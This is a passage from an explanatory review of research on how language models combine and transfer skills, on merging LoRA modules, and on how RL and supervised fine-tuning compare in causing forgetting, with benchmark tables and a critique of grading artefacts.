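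The results depended on the structure of the task:

- When the chain repeated one operation, practice on single steps helped slightly.
- When it mixed insertions and deletions, practice on single steps gave little or no improvement over the base model in Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.
- When a task split into branches whose results had to come together again, single-step training left accuracy close to zero on longer problems, although the model could do nearly all the individual steps.

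Training on chains improved accuracy on all three kinds of chained task. On mixed operations, models trained this way also did about as well on single steps as models trained only on single steps. He et al. give two reasons for the improvement on chains. Small errors compound over a long chain, and the intermediate lists may differ from the ones the model saw in single-step practice. A third possible reason is that each chain contains several operations, so the chain-trained models got more practice overall from the same number of training steps. The chain-trained models still did much worse as branching problems grew longer.

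SFT on short examples of composition may be enough for RL to work on longer ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve several small algebra problems in sequence, using each result in the next. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not improve the model, even though it had all the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

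The reward can partly explain such failures, since a model learns nothing from RL on problems it never solves. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string functions, on which RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. SFT on composed examples first brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget. The same procedure reached 61% on an easier set of functions. But the reward doesn't explain the success in the ball simulations, where a program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

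The ball simulations remain the main exception, since that training included no combinations. But Qwen3's pretraining may have included some, because bouncing-ball programs are a popular informal test of language models and public code contains many simulations with several features at once. Researchers who train a general-purpose model on two skills separately can't be sure that its pretraining didn't combine them.

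How closely the skills are related also matters. In *OMEGA*'s two most successful pairings, training raised accuracy on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill with a similar one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often cancelled or reversed it. Sun, Cao and colleagues found a similar effect in puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. Practice on recognising colour patterns prepared the model to find a particular sequence of colours, but practice on reading the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally hard, did not.

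Some models that appear to combine skills are only handling longer problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two abilities using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They classified solutions by structure. For example, (3 + 5) × (9 − 7) has two equal halves, while 9 − (7 − (5 − 3)) nests each step inside the last. After RL, models could use more numbers than in training and also structures they had not seen, which suggests that they were reusing parts of solutions in new ways. The models learned shallow, balanced structures first and continued to have trouble with expressions nested on the right, like the second example. Two problems with the same numbers and operations can therefore differ in difficulty because of how the parts connect.

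### How skills can interfere with each other

These experiments mostly compare models before and after training. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the order in which small Transformers learned the parts of a task during training. The main network had about 10.6 million parameters and trained on one million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

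The network learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, which is the reverse of the order in which people add. This order stayed the same even when the answers in the training data were written backwards, with the units first. It also held with different random starting weights, with reversed input numbers, in networks of up to 100 million parameters and in a pretrained model with one billion.

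Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. For example, the units digit of the first number has no mutual information with the last digit of the sum, because the other three units digits are random and make every last digit from 0 to 9 equally likely, whatever the first one is. The hundreds digit of the first number does carry information about the thousands digit of the answer. If the first number is below 100, the four numbers add up to 1,548 on average, and if it is 900 or more, they add up to 2,448. Most other pairings of a digit in the first number with a digit in the answer carry no information by themselves, so this pairing gives the network an easy place to start.

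The lower digits become informative once the network has learned about the carries. Suppose the units column produces no carry. Its four digits then add up to at most 9, so if one of them is 7, the last digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. The thousands digit of the answer is the carry from the hundreds column, so learning it helps the network learn the hundreds digit. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network continues down the columns this way, because what it has learned about the higher digits lets it use the relationships in the lower ones.

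During training, the mutual information in the network's predictions rose towards its value in the data for one digit after another, as the error on that digit fell. In a stronger test, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, and the network failed to learn any of the lower digits. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit. After 800,000 steps, it still got each lower digit wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. Randomising the units digit did not stop it from learning the others.

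The dependence isn't always that strict. When answers were in the normal order and only the hundreds digit was random, the network still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long. The measurements don't show how the network represents carries internally. Learning in an unusual order also doesn't necessarily produce a poor result. A network with over 97% accuracy on ordinary four-number sums got 95.2% on sums with the largest possible carry in every column.

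Sorting shows how the order of learning can cause errors. To sort numbers correctly, you compare their lengths first, then their first digits, and look at later digits only to break ties. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort four numbers of three or four digits. It learned about length early, but then learned to order the digits in each of the four positions mostly in parallel. As a result, it sometimes produced numbers that were not in the input.

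For example, the numbers 1000, 6589, 6682 and 9999 are already in order. The two middle numbers differ in the hundreds and units digits. The hundreds digits, 5 and 6, are in ascending order, but the units digits, 9 and 2, are not. A network that sorts each position separately will splice the two numbers together by swapping their units digits, writing 6582 and 6689. Zhao and colleagues found splicing errors of this kind in 6.63% of cases where the two positions conflicted in this way, and in 3.61% where they agreed. The network's total error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%.

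A model can also score well on a test without having a skill the task requires. Another network was trained on numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 9999, 90% of which have four digits. It reached perfect accuracy on similar problems but got less than 10% right when the four numbers in a problem all had different lengths. The random training data had done little to teach it to compare lengths.

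To look for similar weaknesses in language models, Zhao and colleagues made 50 templates from GSM8K word problems that involve adding several amounts. In one, Billy sells DVDs, and each extra clause adds another group of customers and the number they buy. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. All ten became less accurate as the number of added clauses rose from one to six. The models often left out an amount or counted one twice, which the researchers compare to the splicing errors in sorting.

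This comparison is the weakest part of the study. Each extra clause adds a chance of error, so accuracy would fall even in a model that combined its skills properly. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that language models work the same way as their small networks. They also say that their method shows the order of learning and its consequences, but not the mechanisms inside the network. They leave open whether a different curriculum or more detailed supervision would fix the problem.

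### Merging separately trained modules

LoRA appears to offer an easier way to combine skills. Since each LoRA module is a small addition to the same weights, a developer could train one module per skill and then merge them. With two modules, a simple average gives

$$W + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2\right).$$

Another method, Arrow, weights each module separately for each token. Neither method needs new training data, which is useful when the original data is confidential.

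Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested both methods on questions that require two facts. One module learned who is married to whom, the other learned where people live, and the models had to answer where a person's spouse lives. All the facts were invented, so the models could not have learned them in pretraining. Across six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy with the two modules stayed below 10%, even though the models were prompted to give intermediate steps.

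The researchers explain the failure with a simplified one-layer model. Suppose a module changes a single fact. Its effect on an input with internal representation $h$ is

$$\Delta W\,h = (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{k\cdot h}{\lVert k\rVert^2},$$

where $k$ represents the prompt that the module trained on, and $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new answers. If $h$ equals $k$, the module replaces the old answer completely. A question about where a spouse lives partly resembles the training prompts of both modules, so both respond, and the output is a mixture of the spouse's name and a place. Nothing passes the name from the first module to the second. The proof covers only one layer, and a real model has dozens, but the experimental results fit its prediction.

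Combining the modules was much more effective when both had also trained on worked examples of two-step questions about other people. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models.

| Extra training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0–8.8% |
| Single facts and two-step questions, answers only | 1.0–11.8% |
| Single facts and worked two-step questions, in the marriage module only | 8.8–12.7% |
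| The same, in the residence module only | 10.8–35.3% |
| The same, in both modules | 73.5–95.1% |
| Worked two-step questions that pair each relation with a different one, in both modules | 43.1–92.2% |

The last row shows that examples with pairings other than marriage and residence, such as where a person's spouse studied, were often nearly as useful. The modules needed examples of the reasoning pattern, but could then apply it to new facts. This agrees with the RL experiments in which a few short compositions made longer ones possible.

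Merging could also make a model worse at a task it already did well. Chen and colleagues trained one module on school word problems and another on versions with an extra clause, then tested the combination on problems with two extra clauses. Accuracy rose from 5% to at most 10% in a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, it fell from 68% to 34% with simple averaging and to 27% with Arrow. The researchers suspect that the modules, trained on plain-language solutions, made the specialised model less likely to solve problems with code. Training the modules on reusable code instead raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 18% to 20% at best, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored below its original 68%.

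Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) report a contrary result. They concatenated LoRA modules, with a learned weight for each, and improved performance on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Chen and colleagues accept the finding but reply that GSM-Hard mostly keeps the original questions and changes the numbers, while their own test changes the structure of the problem. They add that the method requires extra data for the target task, which developers who want to merge modules often don't have.

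## Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Training a language model on mathematics can improve its programming and its answers to science questions. It helps much less with law, medicine, logic puzzles and questions about tables, and some training methods make other abilities worse. These tasks are the furthest from mathematics, and their measurements are also the least reliable, because a model's score can change by tens of points when only the form of its answers changes.

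### An audit of open models

Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning with the models they started from. They used twelve tests in three groups:

- Mathematics: MATH-500, the AIME papers from 2024 and 2025, and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.
- Other reasoning: GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists).
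- Non-reasoning: IFEval, CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event lasts) and HaluEval (telling factual text from invented text).

To compare models that had improved by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. If a model scores $s_b$ on test $b$ before training and $s'_b$ after it, the index for a group of tests $G$ is

$$\mathrm{TI}_G = 100 \times \frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b \in G} (s'_b - s_b)/s_b}{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{b \in M} (s'_b - s_b)/s_b},$$

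where $M$ is the group of mathematics tests. Each fraction $(s'_b - s_b)/s_b$ is a relative gain, so a rise from 20 to 30 counts as 50%. An index of 100 means that the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores. A negative index means that they fell while mathematics improved.

All nine SFT models for which Huan and colleagues report an index had a negative one on the non-reasoning tests. For example, a reasoning version of Mistral-Small-24B scored 63.7% on AIME 2024, up from 8.3% for the original model, but its IFEval score was 24.7%, down from 81.8%. Eight of the nine had a positive index on other reasoning tests, though it was usually below 35. The six RL models did better. All six had a positive index on other reasoning tests, and five had one on the non-reasoning tests. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

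These models had different developers, training data and starting points, so the audit can't show what caused the differences.

### The same problems, taught in different ways

Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model, after filtering out the bad ones. They report two SFT versions, one with the long exploratory reasoning that Qwen calls thinking and one without it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

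| Test | Before | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
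| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

After RL, the model scored higher on all eight tests outside mathematics, although IFEval rose by less than a point. Both SFT versions improved on GPQA-Diamond and ACPBench but got worse on the other six. The thinking SFT version gained an average of 22 points in mathematics, compared with 26 for the RL model, so a large gain in mathematics doesn't by itself predict how scores on other tests will change. In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers attribute the difference to whether a model trains on its own answers, rather than to RL as such.

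### One planning test dominates the index

The three trained models all score between 65% and 70% on ACPBench, up from 10.7%. For the RL model, that is a relative gain of 511%, compared with 35% on GPQA-Diamond, 37% on LiveCodeBench and 7% on HeadQA. The index averages these four gains, so it mostly reflects ACPBench. Recalculating it for the RL model gives about 148% with ACPBench and 26% without it.

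| Model | Index for other reasoning | Without ACPBench | Average change on the remaining three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 84 | 15 | +9.5 points |
| SFT, thinking | 86 | about 0 | +0.9 points |
| SFT, no thinking | 742 | −25 | −0.9 points |

Mathematics appears to transfer slightly better after thinking SFT than after RL when ACPBench is included, but only the RL model shows a clear gain without ACPBench. The model without thinking barely improved in mathematics, and dividing by that small gain produced the 742.

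In the 2025 version, Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for the RL model and 68.6 for the thinking model. They also report that the RL model averages 60.0 on the four tests, but its four scores average 51.0. These discrepancies are much smaller than the effect of removing one test.

Relative gains also make the index misleading elsewhere in the audit. On the non-reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL rose only from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA and from 1.1% to 2.1% on HaluEval, and its other two scores fell slightly. The formula counts the one-point rise on CoQA as a gain of 333%, and the model's index on these tests is 104.5, which would suggest that its gains transferred completely.

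The index can also make a broad improvement look small. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained an average of 21.6 points on the four other reasoning tests, about twice the 11.0 points gained by Qwen2.5-14B-SimpleRL. Yet its index is 15.8, while the smaller model's is 59.9. DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 3.7% to 34.7% on AIME 2025, and this very large relative gain in mathematics shrinks its index. Changes in percentage points are also an imperfect measure, since a rise from 5% to 15% may be harder to achieve than one from 50% to 60%, but a starting score near zero doesn't inflate them.

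### When the grader can't find the answer

A program that grades thousands of responses has to find the answer in each one. It may look for a single letter, or for a number in a box at the end. If the model puts a correct answer somewhere else, the program marks it wrong. The score therefore depends on how often the program finds an answer and how often those answers are right.

If a model can answer 65% of planning questions correctly, but the grading program finds an answer in only one response in six, the model will score about 11%. Training that teaches it to format every answer so the program can find it will then raise its score to 65% without improving its planning.

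This may be what happened on ACPBench. Random guessing among four options would get about 25% right, but Qwen3-14B-Base got 10.7% and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 0.3%. Missing or unreadable answers can explain scores this far below chance more easily than poor planning can. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 14B model, which had much broader training, scored 64.3% with its thinking mode off, almost the same as the models further trained only on mathematics. Most likely, all these kinds of training taught the model to answer in the expected form.

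Training can also make a model's answers harder for the scoring program to find, which looks like forgetting. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. The two SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. To give the wrong answer that often, a model would need to know nearly all the right answers and give the opposite ones. It is much more likely that the program often found no valid answer.

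Qwen's instruction-tuned model offers a useful check, because it can respond with or without thinking, and Huan and colleagues tested both modes:

| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 70.7% | 5.5% |
| IFEval | 90.5% | 42.9% |
| CoQA | 44.1% | 2.6% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the model can't have forgotten anything. The difference in how it responded lowered the scores by 42 to 65 points, more than SFT did on the same tests in the controlled experiment.

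On MC-TACO, two of the audited models scored exactly 33.9%, while Qwen's thinking mode and the SFT model without thinking both scored exactly 66.1%. The two figures add up to 100%. With yes-or-no grading, these scores would result if one pair of models always answered yes and the other always answered no. In that case, Qwen3-14B-Base's 67.7% before training is barely better than a constant answer, and the RL model's 74.0% is a more meaningful improvement than it seems.

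Even one of the mathematics results looks suspicious. The thinking SFT model's score quadrupled on AIME 2024 but fell slightly on OlympiadBench. Huan and colleagues graded OlympiadBench with the same software they used for ACPBench, CoQA and HaluEval, but they graded AIME with a different package.

All of this is inferred from the scores, and confirming it would require reading the models' raw responses. One example that Huan and colleagues published is consistent with it. They asked for a resignation email and told the models to repeat the request first, with no words before it. The RL model complied and wrote the email. The SFT model began by discussing what it had to do, which broke the instruction, and then produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens without finishing the task. It may still have been able to write a resignation email, but a user would not have received one. A format failure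 can therefore be a real defect, even though it isn't evidence that the model lost the underlying knowledge.

The best evidence of transfer in this experiment is the RL model's gain of 15 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the base model was already well above chance, and 11 on LiveCodeBench, which requires working programs. Better formatting may still explain part of these gains, since some base models in the audit scored far below chance on GPQA-Diamond.

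### Programming improves, law and medicine don't

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open RL models and their starting points on a wider range of subjects, using 16 benchmarks. Four were in mathematics, seven were in programming, and five depended on knowledge, covering medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. To reduce the format problem, the researchers generally left out RL models whose starting point had only been pretrained, since a model with only pretraining may not follow instructions.

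On average, the 18 models improved by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and got 3.2 points worse elsewhere. Ten improved in their own domains, and six improved outside them. The averages depend heavily on three programming models from the Absolute Zero project, which started from Qwen2.5-Coder models that had no instruction training. The 7B version gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14B version gained about 25 in both. Without these three models, the average change is +0.2 points in the training domains and −4.1 elsewhere.

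Starting from an instruction-tuned model didn't completely solve the format problem either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, and a model built on it scored 1.3% after RL on financial questions. Neither score is a good measure of the models' medical knowledge.

Five of the 18 models had trained only on mathematics. The table shows their changes in percentage points.

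| Model | Mathematics | All other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OREAL-7B | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| OREAL-32B | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The five models show no consistent pattern. OREAL-7B improved outside mathematics but not in it, and STILL-3's results were the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning were a general skill. The effects are mostly small, possibly because all five started from models that had already learned from worked solutions and had less left to gain.

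Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They used RL to train separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects, with the same settings for each copy. The training problems did not overlap with the tests.

The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across programming and knowledge combined. Its programming scores rose, but its knowledge scores fell. The copy trained on programming also got worse on the knowledge tests, and training on programming transferred less well to mathematics than training on mathematics did to programming. The researchers conclude that transfer works between domains with similar patterns of reasoning.

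After training on knowledge-based questions, however, the third copy improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests, even though its reward rose by 71% during training. It had learned to answer the training questions without getting better at the benchmark questions about law or medicine. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects are too varied for practice in one to help with another.

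To measure the similarity between domains, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test problems and GPT-4o label each step, for example as planning, carrying out a calculation or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred, using the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P,Q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in the two domains. If planning made up 20% of the steps in one domain and 30% in the other, it would add about 0.04 to the total. The total is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge subjects.

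These figures fit the transfer from mathematics to programming, but they can't explain why transfer goes further in one direction. The divergence between two domains is the same in both directions, yet practice on knowledge questions helped with mathematics and not the other way around. Counting kinds of steps also leaves out their content, and a model can plan and check a legal answer in the right order without knowing the law.

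The result also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They stress that the gap between these gains, about five points, is similar to the gap in the first experiment. But the shift outside mathematics, from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.4, is more important for judging whether mathematics training helps or harms other abilities.

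### Domains that need their own practice

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a set of 92,000 problems with automatically checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation. In the simulation problems, the model predicts a piece of code's output, or works out which input it received, without running it. To test transfer, the researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on one domain at a time, with 3,000 problems from each.

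Scores in mathematics, programming and science tended to rise even when a model was trained on a different domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on that same domain. The patterns were very similar for both model sizes. The results agree with Hu and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics helps with programming. They also make it less surprising that training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics, since many kinds of training seem to raise mathematics scores.

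Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen a lot of mathematics, programming and science during pretraining, so RL in any domain could bring out abilities it already had. In their account, it had seen fewer logic puzzles and tables and had to learn more about them during RL. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the pretraining data or measure how much of it came from each domain.

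Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training in other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Scores improved much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and almost not at all on the hardest tests, such as the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI.

Better formatting would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can solve 60% of easy problems and 3% of hard ones, but a third of its answers are unreadable. It will score 40% and 2%, so fixing the format would add 20 points on the easy test and only one on the hard test. The researchers tried to limit this effect by training each model until its accuracy levelled off, using the same system prompt throughout and testing a larger model that was better at following instructions. These steps make it less likely that one trained model is still learning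 the format while another has finished. They don't correct the untrained model's score, which is the baseline for every gain.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the full GURU set and compared them with models trained mainly on mathematics. All 7B models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B. HiTab consists of questions about tables, and the Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles like those in *OMEGA*.

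| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) | GURU-7B (six domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 77.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.5 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| HiTab | 54.1 | 50.4 | 74.2 |
| Zebra puzzles | 1.0 | 0.6 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 32.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The mathematics models did better than GURU-7B on MATH-500, but GURU-7B did much better on tables, programming and puzzles. The difference on GPQA-Diamond was small, which fits the finding that models need less subject-specific training to improve at science. None of the models had trained on tasks like those in IFEval, and GURU-7B's broader training gave it no clear advantage there.

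The Zebra scores probably exaggerate the difference in logical ability. The grader gave partial credit, so even a badly filled grid should have earned something, yet the mathematics models scored 1% or less. The 32B versions did no better. In the *OMEGA* experiments, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 30% of similar puzzles before any training on them. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that the mathematics models had trouble both finding a solution and presenting it. If so, part of what GURU-7B learned from training on logic was how to write down the answer.

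Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixed set contained the same 3,000 problems per domain, so adding the other domains did little harm. Mixed training worked less well for Hu and colleagues, whose model gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on the knowledge tests. Their models were smaller and had mostly been through reasoning training already, which may account for the difference.

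The choice of mathematics problems also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once on their full range of mathematics problems and once on a harder selection. The table shows the best accuracy within 200 training steps. AMC is a school competition easier than AIME, and MultiHiertt contains questions that require several tables.

| Test | All problems | Harder problems | Difference |
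|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems improved every mathematics score but lowered accuracy on simple programming by 9.2 points. The gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 questions. Accuracy on HumanEval and HiTab collapsed after roughly 100 and 150 steps of training on the harder problems, respectively. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores would have chosen the harder problems without noticing the losses on other tasks.

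## Does the training method decide whether skills transfer?

RL usually disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does, but much of the gap comes from differences in the solutions the model learns from and how long it trains. When researchers match these, SFT can score about as well as RL outside the training domain. Most of the experiments use Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

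### A card game and a walk through the city

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) gave this debate its slogan. Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it with a changed rule.

In the card game, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Suppose the cards are a king, a 6 and two 4s. In training, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24 is a solution. In the test, the same sum comes to 27, so the model needs another solution, such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. The directions are compass directions such as "north" in training, but relative ones such as "left" in the test.

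On the text-only versions, RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0% in the card game and from 80.8% to 91.8% in navigation. SFT lowered it to 3.4% in the card game and 1.3% in navigation. A model that keeps answering "north" when it should answer "left" gets nearly everything wrong, so the drop in navigation doesn't show that the model lost the ability to navigate. These tests mainly measure whether a trained model still follows a stated rule, a narrower question than whether training on mathematics helps with programming.

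SFT can succeed even on the card game. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes much of SFT's failure there to training prompts that never change. If every training example states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still get the training answers right. SFT models trained on varied instructions handled new variants. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder puzzles, such as hands of five cards, and SFT models trained with both changes matched or beat the paper's RL models.

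### How far a model moves from its starting point

The usual explanation for RL's advantage is that it changes a model less than SFT does. SFT makes the example answers more likely, even if they are very different from the model's own. RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives at least occasionally, so it doesn't pull the model towards somebody else's style.

Researchers measure how far a model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's, the divergence is

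$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the trained model rarely gives answers that the base model often gave. Suppose a base model solves a quadratic equation by factorising 40% of the time, solves it with the quadratic formula 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50% of the time. The table shows how RL might change these percentages, and how SFT might change them if all the example solutions use the formula.

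| Model | Factorising | Formula | Wrong | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| After RL | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.27 |
| After SFT | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.58 |

For the RL model, the sum is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.78) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02), or about −0.27 − 0.07 + 1.61 = 1.27. Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the SFT model has moved about twice as far because it almost never factorises any more.

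Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings, each on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on the others. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall in the other scores.

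Some of that fall could come from the answer-format problem that affected Huan and colleagues' comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although their accuracy on the new task was similar. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format, though a changed representation isn't necessarily a lost ability.

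To test their proposal on many more runs, they trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both RL and SFT. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34 to 58%. In the language models, where KL divergence and forgetting are harder to measure, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

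The researchers then chose labels for SFT that were always right but as close as possible to what the network already answered. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. RL therefore has no special protection against forgetting. It tends to find a solution close to the original network, and SFT can too with suitable labels.

This tendency has a mathematical explanation. When the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, the always-right model closest to the base model gives wrong answers zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the right ones in proportion. In the quadratic example, it would factorise 80% of the time and use the formula 20% of the time, keeping the original four-to-one ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a simple form of RL converges on such a closest model. Their proof puts the trained model first in the divergence, the reverse of the order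 above, and assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

The theory can explain why scores on other tasks fall after training on mathematics, but not why some of them rise. Low divergence isn't enough for skills to transfer, because a model that never changes has a divergence of zero and forgets nothing but has no new skills to transfer.

### Whose answers, and how recent

In RL, unlike ordinary SFT, the model produces its own answers and training makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. One method trained the model only on its own correct answers. Another used answers from an outside source but also trained the model to avoid wrong ones. The first behaved like RL and the second like SFT, so the source of the answers mattered more than training against wrong ones.

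In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also trace the advantage to a model's own answers. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the number game Countdown. They then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, including competition mathematics and safety. One version of SFT used answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and another used correct answers the model itself had given before training.

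Both versions caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain on the new task. Training on a model's own answers is therefore not enough to match RL if the answers all date from before training, perhaps because the model changes and they no longer resemble what it would write. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch (one full pass through the training data). This takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step. Smaller updates also reduced forgetting in SFT, but then the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

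RL's advantage is surprising in theory. Many RL methods subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. The ideal model for that combined goal gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

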